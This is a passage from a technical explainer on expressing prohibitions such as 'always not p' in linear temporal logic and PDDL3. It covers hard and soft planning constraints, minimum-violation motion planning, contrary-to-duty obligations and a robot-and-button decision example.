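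The class therefore includes requirements unrelated to danger. Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served, and the newsletter Computer Things gives "The clock never runs backwards" as an example. It also includes requirements that would be harmful to enforce. "The fire alarm never sounds" is a safety property, and so is "the robot is always on the lawn". A contradiction, which no trajectory satisfies, is also a safety property.

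Some requirements that protect people are liveness properties, such as "the ambulance eventually arrives". Classifying □¬p as a safety property describes how it can fail, whatever p is. Whether an agent that satisfies □¬p is safe depends on what p is and what else the agent does.

### Never before, after, between and unless

People often want an agent to avoid something only for part of a run. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, developed a catalog of reusable templates for requirements like these. Their absence pattern is for requirements that something not occur within a scope, the part of the run that the requirement covers. Of the 555 specifications they collected from at least 35 sources, 511 (92%) matched a pattern in the catalog, and 85 of those matched the absence pattern.

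The table shows the absence formulas from the companion page, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, and the number of specifications in the survey. Suppose q means that the owner has just sown new grass and r means that the grass has grown.

| Scope | Formula | If r never comes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globally | □¬p | (no r in the formula) | 41 |
| Before r | ◇r → (¬p U r) | no restriction | 5 |
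| After q | □(q → □¬p) | (no r in the formula) | 12 |
| Between q and r | □((q ∧ ¬r ∧ ◇r) → (¬p U r)) | no restriction | 18 |
| After q until r | □((q ∧ ¬r) → (¬p W r)) | p must stay false from q onward | 9 |

Just over half of the absence specifications had a limited scope, although about 80% of all the specifications were global. Each scope includes the state where it begins and excludes the state where it ends, so the robot may be on the lawn in the state where r becomes true.

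If the new grass never grows, the "between" formula lets a robot drive across the bare soil any number of times, while "after q until r" keeps it off forever. Most owners would want the second behavior, at least until they decided to sow again.

All five formulas are safety properties, but the violation may come later than p. For example, if r in "before r" is now an inspection of the garden, a robot that crosses the lawn before the inspection violates ¬p W r immediately. It has not yet violated ◇r → (¬p U r), because the inspection might never happen. The bad prefix for that formula ends only when the inspector arrives, so a robot that has already crossed could still satisfy it by getting the inspection canceled.

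These formulas are easy to mix up. According to fortiss' bug report *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019), a software tool generated ◇p → (¬p U r) for the absence of p before r, instead of the correct ◇r → (¬p U r). The generated formula is equivalent to ¬p W r, so it also prohibits p when r never occurs.

"Never p unless the owner has given permission" is another of the patterns, precedence, written ¬p W permission. Once the owner gives permission, this formula allows any number of crossings, even if the owner later withdraws that permission. If permission must be in force during each crossing, the formula is □(p → permission).

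Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, built a similar catalog for mobile robots from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. Its 22 patterns include six kinds of avoidance. With p as "the robot is in the place to be avoided" and c as some event, they are:

| Avoidance pattern | Requirement | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Global | □¬p | safety |
| Future | □(c → □¬p) | safety |
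| Past | ¬p U c | neither |
| Upper restricted | p at most n times | safety |
| Lower restricted | p at least n times | liveness |
| Exact restricted | p exactly n times | neither |

Half of these "avoidance" patterns are not safety properties. Lower restricted avoidance requires the robot to visit a place, which is an eventuality. Past avoidance uses the strong until (U), so the robot also fails if c never happens. In the catalog's example, if the robot enters one location, it should not have visited another before. A robot that enters neither location meets that description but violates the formula. A designer who wants only the prohibition should replace U with the weak until (W).

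### Finite trajectories

Alpern and Schneider represent a run that ends as an infinite run that repeats its final state forever. Under this representation, a robot that halts on the street without delivering violates ◇delivered, although no finite beginning of its trajectory is a bad prefix.

The definitions also apply to trajectories that end, provided α and β are both finite and β may be empty. □¬p is still a safety property and ◇q is still a liveness property, but the end of the run now determines whether each is true. If p has not happened by then, □¬p is true. If q has not happened, ◇q is false, so the robot can fail at ◇q by stopping too soon.

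The end-state goal "p is false in the last state" is a liveness property in this setting, because a robot on the lawn can always take another step and leave it.

If every trajectory has exactly N steps, every property is a safety property, because a complete trajectory has no continuation and each violating trajectory is therefore its own bad prefix. This includes ◇q, which becomes "q within N steps", so the classification no longer distinguishes eventuality goals from safety properties.

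Formulas that are equivalent on infinite trajectories can also differ on finite ones. On infinite trajectories, both ¬◇(p ∧ ○◇p) and □(p → ○□¬p) express "p in at most one state". If p means that the robot is on the lawn, and the robot first enters the lawn in the last state of a finite trajectory, the first formula is true but the second is false, because the strong next operator (○) requires another state.

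### Requirements on sets of trajectories

Every requirement so far applies to one trajectory at a time, and a system satisfies it if all of its trajectories do. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" has this form, and is an absence requirement with an "after" scope. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, show that some security requirements don't have this form. For example, a requirement that outsiders learn nothing about a secret depends on how different trajectories compare. They call a requirement on a whole set of trajectories a hyperproperty.

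Suppose neighbors can see the robot's route and must not be able to work out from it whether a parcel contains medicine or books. The robot can take the street or a back lane, and it reveals nothing if it always takes the same one. No property of single trajectories can express this requirement, because it would have to accept both a robot that always takes the street and one that always takes the lane, and therefore all four combinations of contents and route. It would then also accept a robot that takes medicine by the street and books by the lane, which reveals the contents on every trip.

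HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can express the requirement because its formulas can refer to several trajectories at once. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives this formula for observational determinism, where l is the public input and o is what an observer can see:

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → □(o_π ↔ o_π′)

Any two trajectories π and π′ that start with the same public input look the same to the observer at every step. The public input could be the customer's address, and the visible output could be the robot's position.

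Removing trajectories from a system can never make it violate □¬p, or any other property of single trajectories, but it can make it violate a hyperproperty, which is a property of the whole set of trajectories. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer changes the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, every remaining run was possible before, but the output now reveals the secret.

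## Trajectory constraints in planning languages

The goal of a classical planning problem describes only the end state, so it cannot express □¬p. Bacchus and Kabanza brought temporal logic into a working planner, TLPlan, but used it to guide the search. The planning language PDDL3 later let users state conditions on the whole trajectory as part of the problem.

### Formula progression in TLPlan

TLPlan searches forward from the initial state, trying actions and computing the states they lead to, and stops when a state satisfies the end-state goal. The number of possible plans grows exponentially, so Bacchus and Kabanza let the user supply an LTL formula that good plans satisfy. TLPlan drops a partial plan once it detects that no continuation can satisfy the formula.

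The planner doesn't recheck the whole partial plan after each new action. It labels every state with the formula that the rest of the trajectory has to satisfy, and it updates this label by a procedure called progression. If φ contains no temporal operators, Progress(φ, s) is TRUE when φ is true in s and FALSE otherwise. The main temporal rules are:

- Progress(○f, s) = f
- Progress(□f, s) = Progress(f, s) ∧ □f
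- Progress(◇f, s) = Progress(f, s) ∨ ◇f
- Progress(f U g, s) = Progress(g, s) ∨ (Progress(f, s) ∧ (f U g))

The rule for □ splits "always f" into a test of the present state and the same requirement on all later states. Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a formula is true at sᵢ exactly when its progression through sᵢ is true at sᵢ₊₁. The table applies the rules to the delivery across the lawn.

| After state | □¬p becomes | ◇¬p becomes | ◇delivered becomes |
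|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, depot | TRUE ∧ □¬p = □¬p | TRUE | ◇delivered |
| s₁, depot | □¬p | TRUE | ◇delivered |
| s₂, lawn | FALSE ∧ □¬p = **FALSE** | TRUE | ◇delivered |
| s₃, door | FALSE | TRUE | ◇delivered |
| s₄, door | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |

Given the formula □¬p, TLPlan abandons this route at s₂, along with every longer plan that begins the same way. The negated goal ◇¬p becomes TRUE at the depot and has no further effect on the search. The formula ◇delivered stays unchanged until the parcel arrives. If the battery died, it would stay unchanged forever, because progression cannot detect that an eventuality has become impossible.

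A progressed formula can also store the information the planner needs about past states. The formula □(p → ○¬p) allows the robot to be on the lawn, but never for two states in a row. Progressing it through s₂ gives □(p → ○¬p) ∧ ¬p, so the robot must be off the lawn in the next state.

Without quantifiers, progression takes time proportional to the size of the formula, while testing whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete. Bacchus and Kabanza use progression because it is faster, accepting that it fails to detect some hopeless plans, such as a delivery with a dead battery.

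TLPlan's published algorithm tests whether a state satisfies the end-state goal before it progresses the formula through that state, so it never tests □¬p in the last state of a plan. If the goal were only that the robot had left the depot, TLPlan could return the one-action plan of driving onto the lawn. This does little harm when the formula only guides the search, but a user who requires □¬p needs every state checked.

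### The PDDL3 operators

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language of the International Planning Competition. A domain file describes the available actions, and a problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. Up to version 2.2, a plan was valid if its last state satisfied the goal. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) changed this definition for the fifth competition, in 2006, so that the whole trajectory has to satisfy the goal. *Deterministic planning in the fifth international planning competition* (Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues, 2009) gives the full account of the language.

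Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, list the formal meaning of the six operators that involve no numbers:

| Constraint | A trajectory s₀, …, sₙ satisfies it if and only if |
|---|---|
| `(at end φ)` | φ is true in sₙ |
| `(always φ)` | φ is true in every sᵢ |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ is true in at least one sᵢ |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | for every sᵢ where φ is true, there is some j ≥ i such that φ is true from sᵢ to sⱼ and false in every state after sⱼ |
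| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | for every sᵢ where φ is true, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j ≥ i |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | for every sᵢ where φ is true, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j < i |

Four more operators (`within`, `always-within`, `hold-during` and `hold-after`) take times as well as conditions.

`at-most-once` allows a single visit, which may last for several states. Gerevini and Long also give an LTL version, □(φ → (φ U □¬φ)), but its strong until requires φ to eventually become false. If the robot drives onto the lawn once and the plan ends there, the trajectory satisfies the definition in the table but violates the formula. Replacing U with weak until (W) removes the difference.

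`sometime-before` expresses "not until", and its arguments are easy to reverse. `(sometime-before p permission)` means that permission must come before any visit to the lawn. It is slightly stricter than ¬p W permission, under which the robot may be on the lawn in the state where permission first becomes true. Neither formula requires permission if the robot stays off the lawn.

Gerevini and Long did not let users nest the operators, and they left out "next" on purpose. When several actions run at once, an unrelated one may produce the next state, so a condition on that state may have little to do with what the user intended.

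PDDL3 has no keyword for "never", so the user writes "never p" as `(always (not p))`. In Gerevini and Long's example, "a fragile block can never have something above it" becomes an `always` constraint that every fragile block is clear. Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues' *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0* allows `not` inside an operator but not in front of one, so `(not (sometime p))` is ungrammatical even though it would mean the same as `(always (not p))`.

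The grammar still accepts two wrong versions of "avoid p". One is `(sometime (not p))`, the negated goal ◇¬p. The other is a bare `(not p)` in the goal, which PDDL3 treats as `(at end (not p))` so that older problem files keep their meaning. Without a temporal operator, ¬p therefore applies to the first state in LTL but to the last state in PDDL3.

### A problem file for the delivery

The following file describes the delivery, assuming a domain file with the actions `load`, `move` and `unload`.

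```
(define (problem parcel)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:requirements :typing :negative-preconditions :constraints)
  (:objects depot lawn street drive door - place)
  (:init (robot-at depot) (parcel-at depot)
         (path depot lawn) (path lawn door)
         (path depot street) (path street drive) (path drive door))
  (:goal (parcel-at door))
  (:constraints (always (not (robot-at lawn)))))
```

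Two plans that achieve the goal are:

| | Across the lawn | By the street |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | load, move to lawn, move to door, unload | load, move to street, move to drive, move to door, unload |
| Robot's place | depot, depot, **lawn**, door, door | depot, depot, street, drive, door, door |
| `(parcel-at door)` in the last state | true | true |
| `(always (not (robot-at lawn)))` | false at s₂ | true |
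| Valid plan | no | yes |

Both plans would be valid if the user deleted the last line of the file or moved `(not (robot-at lawn))` into the goal.

*Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that can discard a partial plan when a new action breaks an `always` constraint. If the constraint is that a pallet stays clear, for example, the planner rejects any plan that puts a crate on it. The planner can reject a plan for breaking an `at end` condition only when the plan is complete.

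Users can also put constraints in the domain file, where they apply to every problem. Gerevini and Long had in mind safety conditions, laws and operating procedures, which a valid plan must respect even though the agent is physically able to break them. But PDDL3 formally treats a constraint as one more goal that every valid plan must satisfy, so `(sometime (robot-at lawn))` is a constraint just as the prohibition is.

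### Hard constraints and preferences

The constraint in the file is hard, so if roadworks close the street, the problem has no valid plan. A user who would rather have the parcel than the perfect lawn can make the constraint soft by labeling it a preference and giving it a price:

```
(:constraints
  (preference keep-off (always (not (robot-at lawn)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time) (* 5 (is-violated keep-off))))
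```

PDDL3 treats every preference as true when checking whether a plan is valid, so violating one never makes a plan invalid. Violations affect only the metric, where `is-violated` gives the number of preferences with a given name that the plan violates. If each action takes one unit of time, the plan across the lawn has a metric value of 4 + 5 = 9 and the plan by the street has a value of 5. If the street is closed, the robot crosses the lawn.

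The weight has to exceed 1 for the preference to affect this choice. At 0.5, the lawn costs 4.5 and the robot drives over the grass to save a single move. Gerevini and Long acknowledge that weights are hard to set when a constraint should always take priority, because the weight must be larger than any saving a violation could bring, and that figure may be unknown. For one constraint C competing with time, they suggest minimizing

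`(+ (is-violated C) (- 1 (/ 1 (total-time))))`.

The part that depends on time stays below 1 however long the plan is. The route by the street then costs 0.8 and the route across the lawn costs 1.75.

A prohibition may also carry one of the smallest penalties in a planning problem. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long reproduce a competition problem in which trucks buy goods at markets and store them in a depot. The preference that two trucks never be at the same market, written with `always`, has a weight of 2, compared with 13 for the preference to keep one kind of goods stocked ahead of another.

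### After a violation

A violation of □¬p is permanent, but this makes no difference while the planner can choose another plan. If wind pushes the robot onto the lawn during the delivery and it has to replan from there, however, the new initial state already violates `(always (not (robot-at lawn)))`, so no plan is valid, not even driving straight off the lawn.

The soft version has a different fault, which is that `is-violated` can only be 0 or 1 for any one preference. Percassi and Gerevini's translation for ordinary planners makes this explicit by giving each preference a single "violated" flag and applying the penalty once, at the end of the plan. In their analysis, an action can clear the flag of a `sometime-after` preference by bringing about the missing event, but no action can clear the flag of an `always` preference.

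Applying the penalty only once can encourage further violations. Suppose the robot has to deliver ten parcels, one at a time, with a penalty of 50 for violating `keep-off`, and the street is closed for one of the trips. Crossing the grass on that trip adds 50 to the metric, and any other crossing adds no further penalty. A planner that minimizes the metric will therefore send the robot over the grass on the other nine trips too, because each crossing saves a move.

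PDDL3 offers two partial remedies. One is to state a separate preference for each object. Gerevini and Long show how much the position of the word `forall` matters, using a group of tourists who should all visit Paris:

```
(preference VisitParis
  (forall (?x - tourist) (sometime (at ?x Paris))))

(forall (?x - tourist)
  (preference VisitParis (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

If three tourists miss Paris, the first version counts one violation and the second counts three. A robot with ten customers could likewise have one preference per lawn, so that after ruining one lawn it would still be penalized for ruining any of the other nine. But crossing the same lawn again would add no penalty.

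The other remedy is to put a preference in an action's precondition. PDDL3 then counts a violation each time the agent performs the action without satisfying the preference. If `move` has a precondition preference that the destination not be a lawn, each move onto a lawn adds to the plan's penalty. But the penalty doesn't depend on how long the robot stays there. Gerevini and Long left degrees of violation, such as how long an `always` constraint is false, to later versions of the language.

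### Minimum-violation planning

Robotics researchers have developed measures of this kind for self-driving cars. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, consider a car that should always stay in the right lane but reaches a point where the lane is blocked. They define a trajectory's "level of unsafety" as the smallest number of states one would have to erase for the rest to satisfy the rule, multiplied by the rule's priority.

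Satisfying □¬p requires erasing exactly the states where p is true. The delivery across the lawn therefore has a level of 1 times the priority, and ten such crossings have a level of 10 times the priority. In continuous time, the measure uses the duration of the erased parts. Erasing states cannot add a delivery that didn't happen, so the measure suits safety properties but not eventualities.

Among the trajectories that reach the goal, the planner keeps those with the lowest level of unsafety, then takes the fastest of them. When there are several classes of rules, it compares trajectories in lexicographic order, starting with the most important class and using the others only to break ties. The planner gives each rule an automaton with extra transitions that ignore a violation but add a penalty, so finding the best trajectory becomes a shortest-path problem. Wongpiromsarn et al. (2023)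 also use this formulation in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*.

This planner puts reaching the goal ahead of obeying the rules, so it will never abandon a trip to avoid breaking one. If every route to the destination involves a collision, it will choose the route with the least bad collision. A prohibition that should take priority over the task therefore has to remain a hard constraint.

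Counting states or seconds also ignores how serious a violation is at each moment. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, argue that LTL's true-or-false values give an optimizer too little guidance. Signal temporal logic attaches a number, called robustness, to each formula. The number is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size indicates by how much. In the standard version, negation changes the sign, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "always" takes the minimum over time.

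Let the robustness of ¬p be the robot's distance in meters from the edge of the lawn, counted as negative when the robot is on the grass. The robustness of □¬p is the minimum of these values along the route, so a route with distances 3, 1, −0.5 and 2 has a robustness of −0.5. This gives an optimizer different values for a wheel on the edge and a drive through the middle. But the minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that has gone half a meter onto the grass can stay at that depth, or return to it, without lowering the robustness. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines how far a violation extends in space with how long it lasts.

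Their opening example is a car behind a broken-down vehicle, with five possible trajectories. The car makes no progress if it stays in its lane, and the worst trajectory ends in a collision. Three of the others make similar progress past the obstacle, and the best of these returns to the lane afterward.

### Contrary-to-duty obligations

A driver has a duty to return to their lane only if they have left it. Philosophers and legal theorists study such duties in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) defines a contrary-to-duty obligation as one that arises only if a primary obligation is not fulfilled, and gives the example of Article 20 of the Act, where a violation triggers a duty to take corrective action. For the lawn, the primary and contrary-to-duty obligations would be "keep off the grass" and "if you are on the grass,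 get off at once".

Standard deontic logic calls something obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where everyone does everything they should. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains why this definition fails for the second duty. A robot on the grass is already in a less than ideal world, and it remains in one even if it gets off immediately. The logic needs more than two levels of ideality to express that leaving is better than staying.

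A hard □¬p has the same limitation, since it divides trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Adding the second duty as another hard constraint doesn't change which trajectories are acceptable. If p is never true, □(p → ○¬p) holds automatically, so □¬p ∧ □(p → ○¬p) is equivalent to □¬p.

Two preferences with separate penalties can express the difference. Let `keep-off` be the preference above, with a weight of 10, and let `leave` have a weight of 5 and the content

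`(always-within 1 (robot-at lawn) (not (robot-at lawn)))`,

which means that whenever the robot is on the lawn, it is off again within one step.

| Robot's behavior | `keep-off` | `leave` | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the lawn | satisfied | satisfied | 0 |
| On the lawn for one state | violated | satisfied | 10 |
| On the lawn for three states in a row | violated | violated | 15 |

*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) builds the second duty into the planner. The planner never chooses an action that could foreseeably lead to a forbidden state, so if the robot is in one, some outside force must have put it there. The next actions the planner chooses always clear the violation, which would get the robot off the lawn after the gust of wind. If it can find no such actions, it notifies the user.

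Legal scholars and computer scientists have drawn different conclusions about temporal logic from such cases. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) presents a paradox involving obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty obligations, and argues that LTL may be unsuitable for checking compliance with real norms. One difficulty is that the law can treat behavior as legal if the violator compensates for the violation, even though complying would have been better. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replies that the argument refutes only one translation, which reads "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". This diagnosis fits the planning case, where LTL can easily describe both the crossing and the return, and the trouble comes from treating the prohibition as a fact about every trajectory the planner may consider.

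Another approach is to record violations as facts that other rules can refer to. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes earlier work that labeled each violation with the norm's number, which was enough to handle certain paradoxes and contrary-to-duty obligations. PDDL3's named preferences are similar, but its grammar allows `is-violated` only in the metric. A PDDL3 constraint can't begin "if `keep-off` has been violated", so `leave` has to refer to the lawn directly.

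*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) defines compensation as a set of obligations that come into force after a violation and make amends for it once fulfilled. An agent can violate these obligations too, so they may have compensations of their own. Suppose the robot can reseed the grass, and each crossing makes `reseeded` false until it does so. If the user replaces `keep-off` with `(sometime-after (robot-at lawn) (reseeded))`, a robot that crosses and reseeds incurs no penalty, just like one that took the street. If the user keeps both preferences, reseeding reduces the total penalty, but the plan still incurs the penalty for crossing.

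## Does "always not p" remove the negated-goal paradoxes?

Replacing a negated goal with □¬p removes the passing-violation paradox and mostly removes the dropped-goal and manufactured-removal paradoxes. In the two button cases, how the agent uses the formula matters more than the formula itself. An agent that treats □¬hurt as something to bring about can still derive a reason to press the button.

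Three forms of "avoid p" are worth comparing: ¬p in the last state, ◇¬p and □¬p.

### The three cases without the button

The delivery across the lawn already settles the passing violation: both weaker forms accept the trip, and only □¬p rejects it.

A programmer can lose this advantage by implementing □¬p as a reactive maintenance goal, which allows the violation and then repairs it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes maintenance goals as safety properties but focuses on the reactive kind, so the Mars robot in its example refuels only after its fuel has dropped below the threshold.

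Dropping the goal at the depot is reasonable for ◇¬p, which is already satisfied there. The other two forms remain undecided until the run ends, so dropping them at the depot is a mistake.

Dastani and colleagues avoid the mistake with their indefinite maintenance goal. If the robot is already on the grass when it receives the instruction, it suspends □¬p, adopts the goal of achieving ¬p, gets off the grass, and only then adopts the maintenance goal. This trajectory violates □¬p from its first state, but the robot gets off the grass and stays off, as most owners would want.

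These rules depend on the assumption that ¬p never becomes false once the agent has adopted the maintenance goal. Dastani and colleagues justify it by citing existing methods in which an agent looks ahead and avoids courses of action that would violate the goal. The lookahead keeps the robot off the grass, and the stored goal only supplies the condition to check.

In the manufactured removal, the designer rewards the robot each time it leaves the lawn, which gives it a reason to step onto the lawn in order to step off. None of the three forms contains such a reward, so none creates this incentive. The two weaker forms would still allow the robot to step onto the lawn for another reason.

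If the designer keeps the reward and adds □¬p, the constraint has to be hard. Under Gerevini and Long's rules for PDDL3, violating a preference with a penalty of 50 subtracts 50 from the robot's total only once, so with a reward of 1 for each removal, the robot has a net gain from the 51st crossing onward.

Kowalski discusses a similar possibility in *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*. A fox has the goal that if it becomes hungry, it has food and eats it. In theory, the fox could make this conditional true by getting hungry on purpose and then eating. Kowalski assumes that agents don't do this, because it creates unnecessary work. He adds in a footnote that the fox could also satisfy the goal by not becoming hungry.

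With "if you are on the lawn, get off", staying off the lawn is what the owner wants. A robot that never touches the grass already satisfies the conditional, so it gains nothing by going on the lawn in order to leave it. But Kowalski's assumption doesn't carry over to the reward for removals, because the robot gets that reward only by going on the lawn and coming off.

### The button as a decision problem

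Xu's two beliefs about the button don't specify how often the light is on or what happens when the agent doesn't press it. The following decision problem fills these gaps. It is one interpretation of the example and is not part of Xu's paper.

- The agent starts unhurt and takes ten steps. At each step it sees whether the light is on and then either presses or does nothing.
- The light is on with probability 1/7 at each step, independently of the other steps.
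- Pressing under the light leads to hurt with probability 0.7. Nothing else causes hurt.
- Hurt lasts for one state.

An agent that presses at every step gets hurt with probability 1/7 × 0.7 = 0.1 each time, which matches the belief that pressing in general leads to no hurt with frequency 0.9. The table gives the probability that each policy satisfies each form.

| Policy | ¬hurt at the end | ◇¬hurt | □¬hurt | Expected presses |
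|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Press only when the light is off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.6 |
| Press only when the light is on | 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Always press | 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 10 |
| Press at every step except the last | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 9 |

The figure of 0.35 is 0.9¹⁰, and it would fall toward 0 over a longer run. Always pressing is no worse than pressing only under the light, because the other presses are harmless. Every policy satisfies ◇¬hurt with certainty, because the agent starts unhurt.

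A planner that maximizes the probability of □¬hurt will therefore never take the harmful action of pressing under the light. The end-state form protects the agent only at the last step. Before then, the agent can press under the light any number of times, as the bottom row shows, because any hurt will have passed by the end. If hurt were a permanent injury, the end-state form would give the same probabilities as □¬hurt.

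□¬hurt does not rule out the needless act, because never pressing and pressing only when the light is off both satisfy it with probability 1. The formula gives the agent no reason to make the needless presses, but a planner that breaks ties at random may still choose the policy with eight or nine of them.

Any penalty for pressing breaks the tie. Planning researchers have studied the same problem as how to remove unnecessary actions from plans. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) calls part of a plan redundant if the plan remains valid without it, and calls a plan with no redundant parts perfectly justified. Planners that look for any valid plan rather than the best one often leave in redundant actions.

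According to *ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning questions for testing language models, every action in an optimal plan is needed. This only helps if each action counts against a plan, since otherwise a plan with a needless press can still be optimal. Finding unnecessary actions is NP-hard in general, but a program can quickly check whether one action, or two consecutive actions, can be removed. It can therefore catch a single needless press by deleting it and testing whether the remaining plan still satisfies □¬hurt and achieves the other goals.

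A designer can also make inaction the default. *Arguing for Decisions* (2013) presents a model of decision making with positive goals, which the agent pursues, and negative goals, which it avoids. The model assumes that a goal of either kind is not true unless information shows otherwise. If "unhurt" is a positive goal, the agent assumes it will be hurt and has to find a way to prevent that. If "hurt" is a negative goal, the agent assumes it will be unhurt. The agent prefers being unhurt in both versions, but only the first gives it a reason to look for something to do.

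### Goal role and constraint role

The decision problem might suggest that □¬hurt cures the button case because it covers the whole trajectory. Four observations point to a different explanation:

1. A planner can avoid the harmful press with an end-state form. Suppose the light is on and the agent has one decision to make. Pressing leaves it unhurt at the end with probability 0.3, and not pressing leaves it unhurt with probability 1. A planner that compares the two options doesn't press.
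2. A reasoner can derive the press from □¬hurt. Suppose it believes press ⇒ □¬hurt ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩, meaning that a press is usually followed by a period without any hurt. In the decision problem, this is correct on average for an agent that presses once and then leaves the button alone. If □¬hurt is an ordinary goal with truth value ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩, backward reasoning produces press! ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩, the same result as with ¬hurt.
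3. So changing the formula to □¬hurt is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent the press in the one-decision version. The planner and the reasoner differ in how they use the formula.
4. The passing violation does depend on the formula. No amount of comparison lets a planner with an end-state form tell the two delivery routes apart, but □¬p does.

The reasoner in the second observation should also believe, with a frequency of 1.0, that not pressing leads to □¬hurt, which would give it a stronger reason to leave the button alone. But to act on that reason, it has to compare acting with not acting, as the planner did. The backward rule includes no such comparison. It turns any sufficient means into a goal, even if the desired result would have happened anyway.

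The first observation also has a limit. If hurt comes and goes over ten steps, it is a temporary violation, so an agent whose formula covers only the end state will accept it. Preventing repeated harmful presses requires both the comparison and the formula that covers the whole trajectory.

The comparison matters because the same belief about pressing can support opposite decisions. Suppose leaving the button alone also leads to hurt one time in five, and everything else stays the same. Both of Xu's beliefs about pressing remain correct, but never pressing now satisfies □¬hurt with probability only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Pressing only when the light is off raises that probability to 0.75. Presses that were needless before are now useful, and the agent can discover this only by considering what happens when it doesn't press.

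Using □¬hurt as a constraint solves the button case in a slightly different way. A constraint rules out some policies but gives the agent no reason to choose any of the others. If the agent may choose only policies that never lead to hurt, it can't press the button when the light is on. It may press when the light is off, but it needs some other reason to do so, such as food.

Requirements engineers apply a practical version of this idea in the KAOS method described by van Lamsweerde. They connect goals to operations by adding conditions for performing the operations, and the agent responsible for a goal restricts its behavior accordingly. For the button, the engineer could add "the light is off" as a required precondition of pressing. In the original decision problem, this precondition guarantees □¬hurt and can never give the agent a reason to press.

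Xu's anti-goals resemble this use of □¬p despite the different notation, since neither treats the absence of hurt as an event to produce. But an anti-goal gives reasons of varying strength against an action, while a hard constraint rules the action out.

### When avoiding hurt requires a press

Suppose instead that the agent gets hurt whenever it doesn't press while the light is on, as in Xu's Do to Avoid case. An agent that never presses stays unhurt for ten steps only if the light never comes on, which has probability (6/7)¹⁰, or about 0.21. An agent that presses whenever the light is on is certain to stay unhurt. A planner that maximizes the probability of □¬hurt therefore presses whenever the light is on.

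The planner doesn't need a separate "prevent" operation, because its model already includes what happens without a press. A hard constraint leads to the same behavior by ruling out trajectories that contain hurt. Once the light comes on, every trajectory without a press contains hurt, so only those with a press remain.

This works only if the model's state can change while the agent does nothing. In a classical planning problem only actions change the state, so the designer would have to add a "wait" action that leads to hurt under the light and fix the number of steps. Otherwise the planner could return an empty plan, which satisfies □¬hurt because it ends before hurt becomes true.

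A penalty for pressing can now work against avoidance. Suppose each press incurs a penalty of 1 and the agent receives a single penalty W if it is hurt at any point. Over ten steps, the average total penalty is about 1.43 for pressing under the light and about 0.79W for never pressing. If W is below about 1.8, never pressing has the lower average penalty, so the penalty meant to prevent needless presses also discourages useful ones. With □¬hurt as a hard constraint, the press penalty can only affect the choice among policies that avoid hurt.

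Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished suppressing p from forbearing to produce it in *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*. An agent can suppress p only if p is false and would become true unless the agent prevented it. Keeping a door closed, for example, counts as an act only if the door would otherwise open. An agent forbears to produce p if it could bring p about but doesn't.

In the original button case, leaving the button alone while the light is on is forbearing to produce hurt. When the light is off, no hurt is coming, so pressing doesn't suppress any. In Do to Avoid, pressing while the light is on does suppress hurt.

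Whether the agent suppresses p or forbears to produce it, p was false and remains false. □¬p describes only that result. Determining which of the two the agent must do requires the model of what would happen otherwise. The test for redundant actions uses the same information. In the original case, the plan stays valid if we delete a press made when the light is off, but in Do to Avoid, deleting the press made while the light is on makes the plan invalid.

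### Acting without a complete model

The planner's advantage depends on an accurate model of what happens after pressing and not pressing, with the light on and off. If the model omits that pressing with the light on hurts the agent, every policy appears to satisfy □¬hurt with probability 1. If the agent then pressed with the light on, the formula would correctly classify the trajectory as a violation, but only after the agent had been hurt.

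Xu's system can work without such a model. It treats a statement outside its knowledge as unknown rather than false, and it can revise its beliefs, goals and anti-goals as evidence arrives. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether each possible event is good or bad.

As in Do to Avoid, the system also learns from experience the comparison that the planner needs from the start. A planner whose model lacks this comparison can learn it only if the designer adds a learning method.

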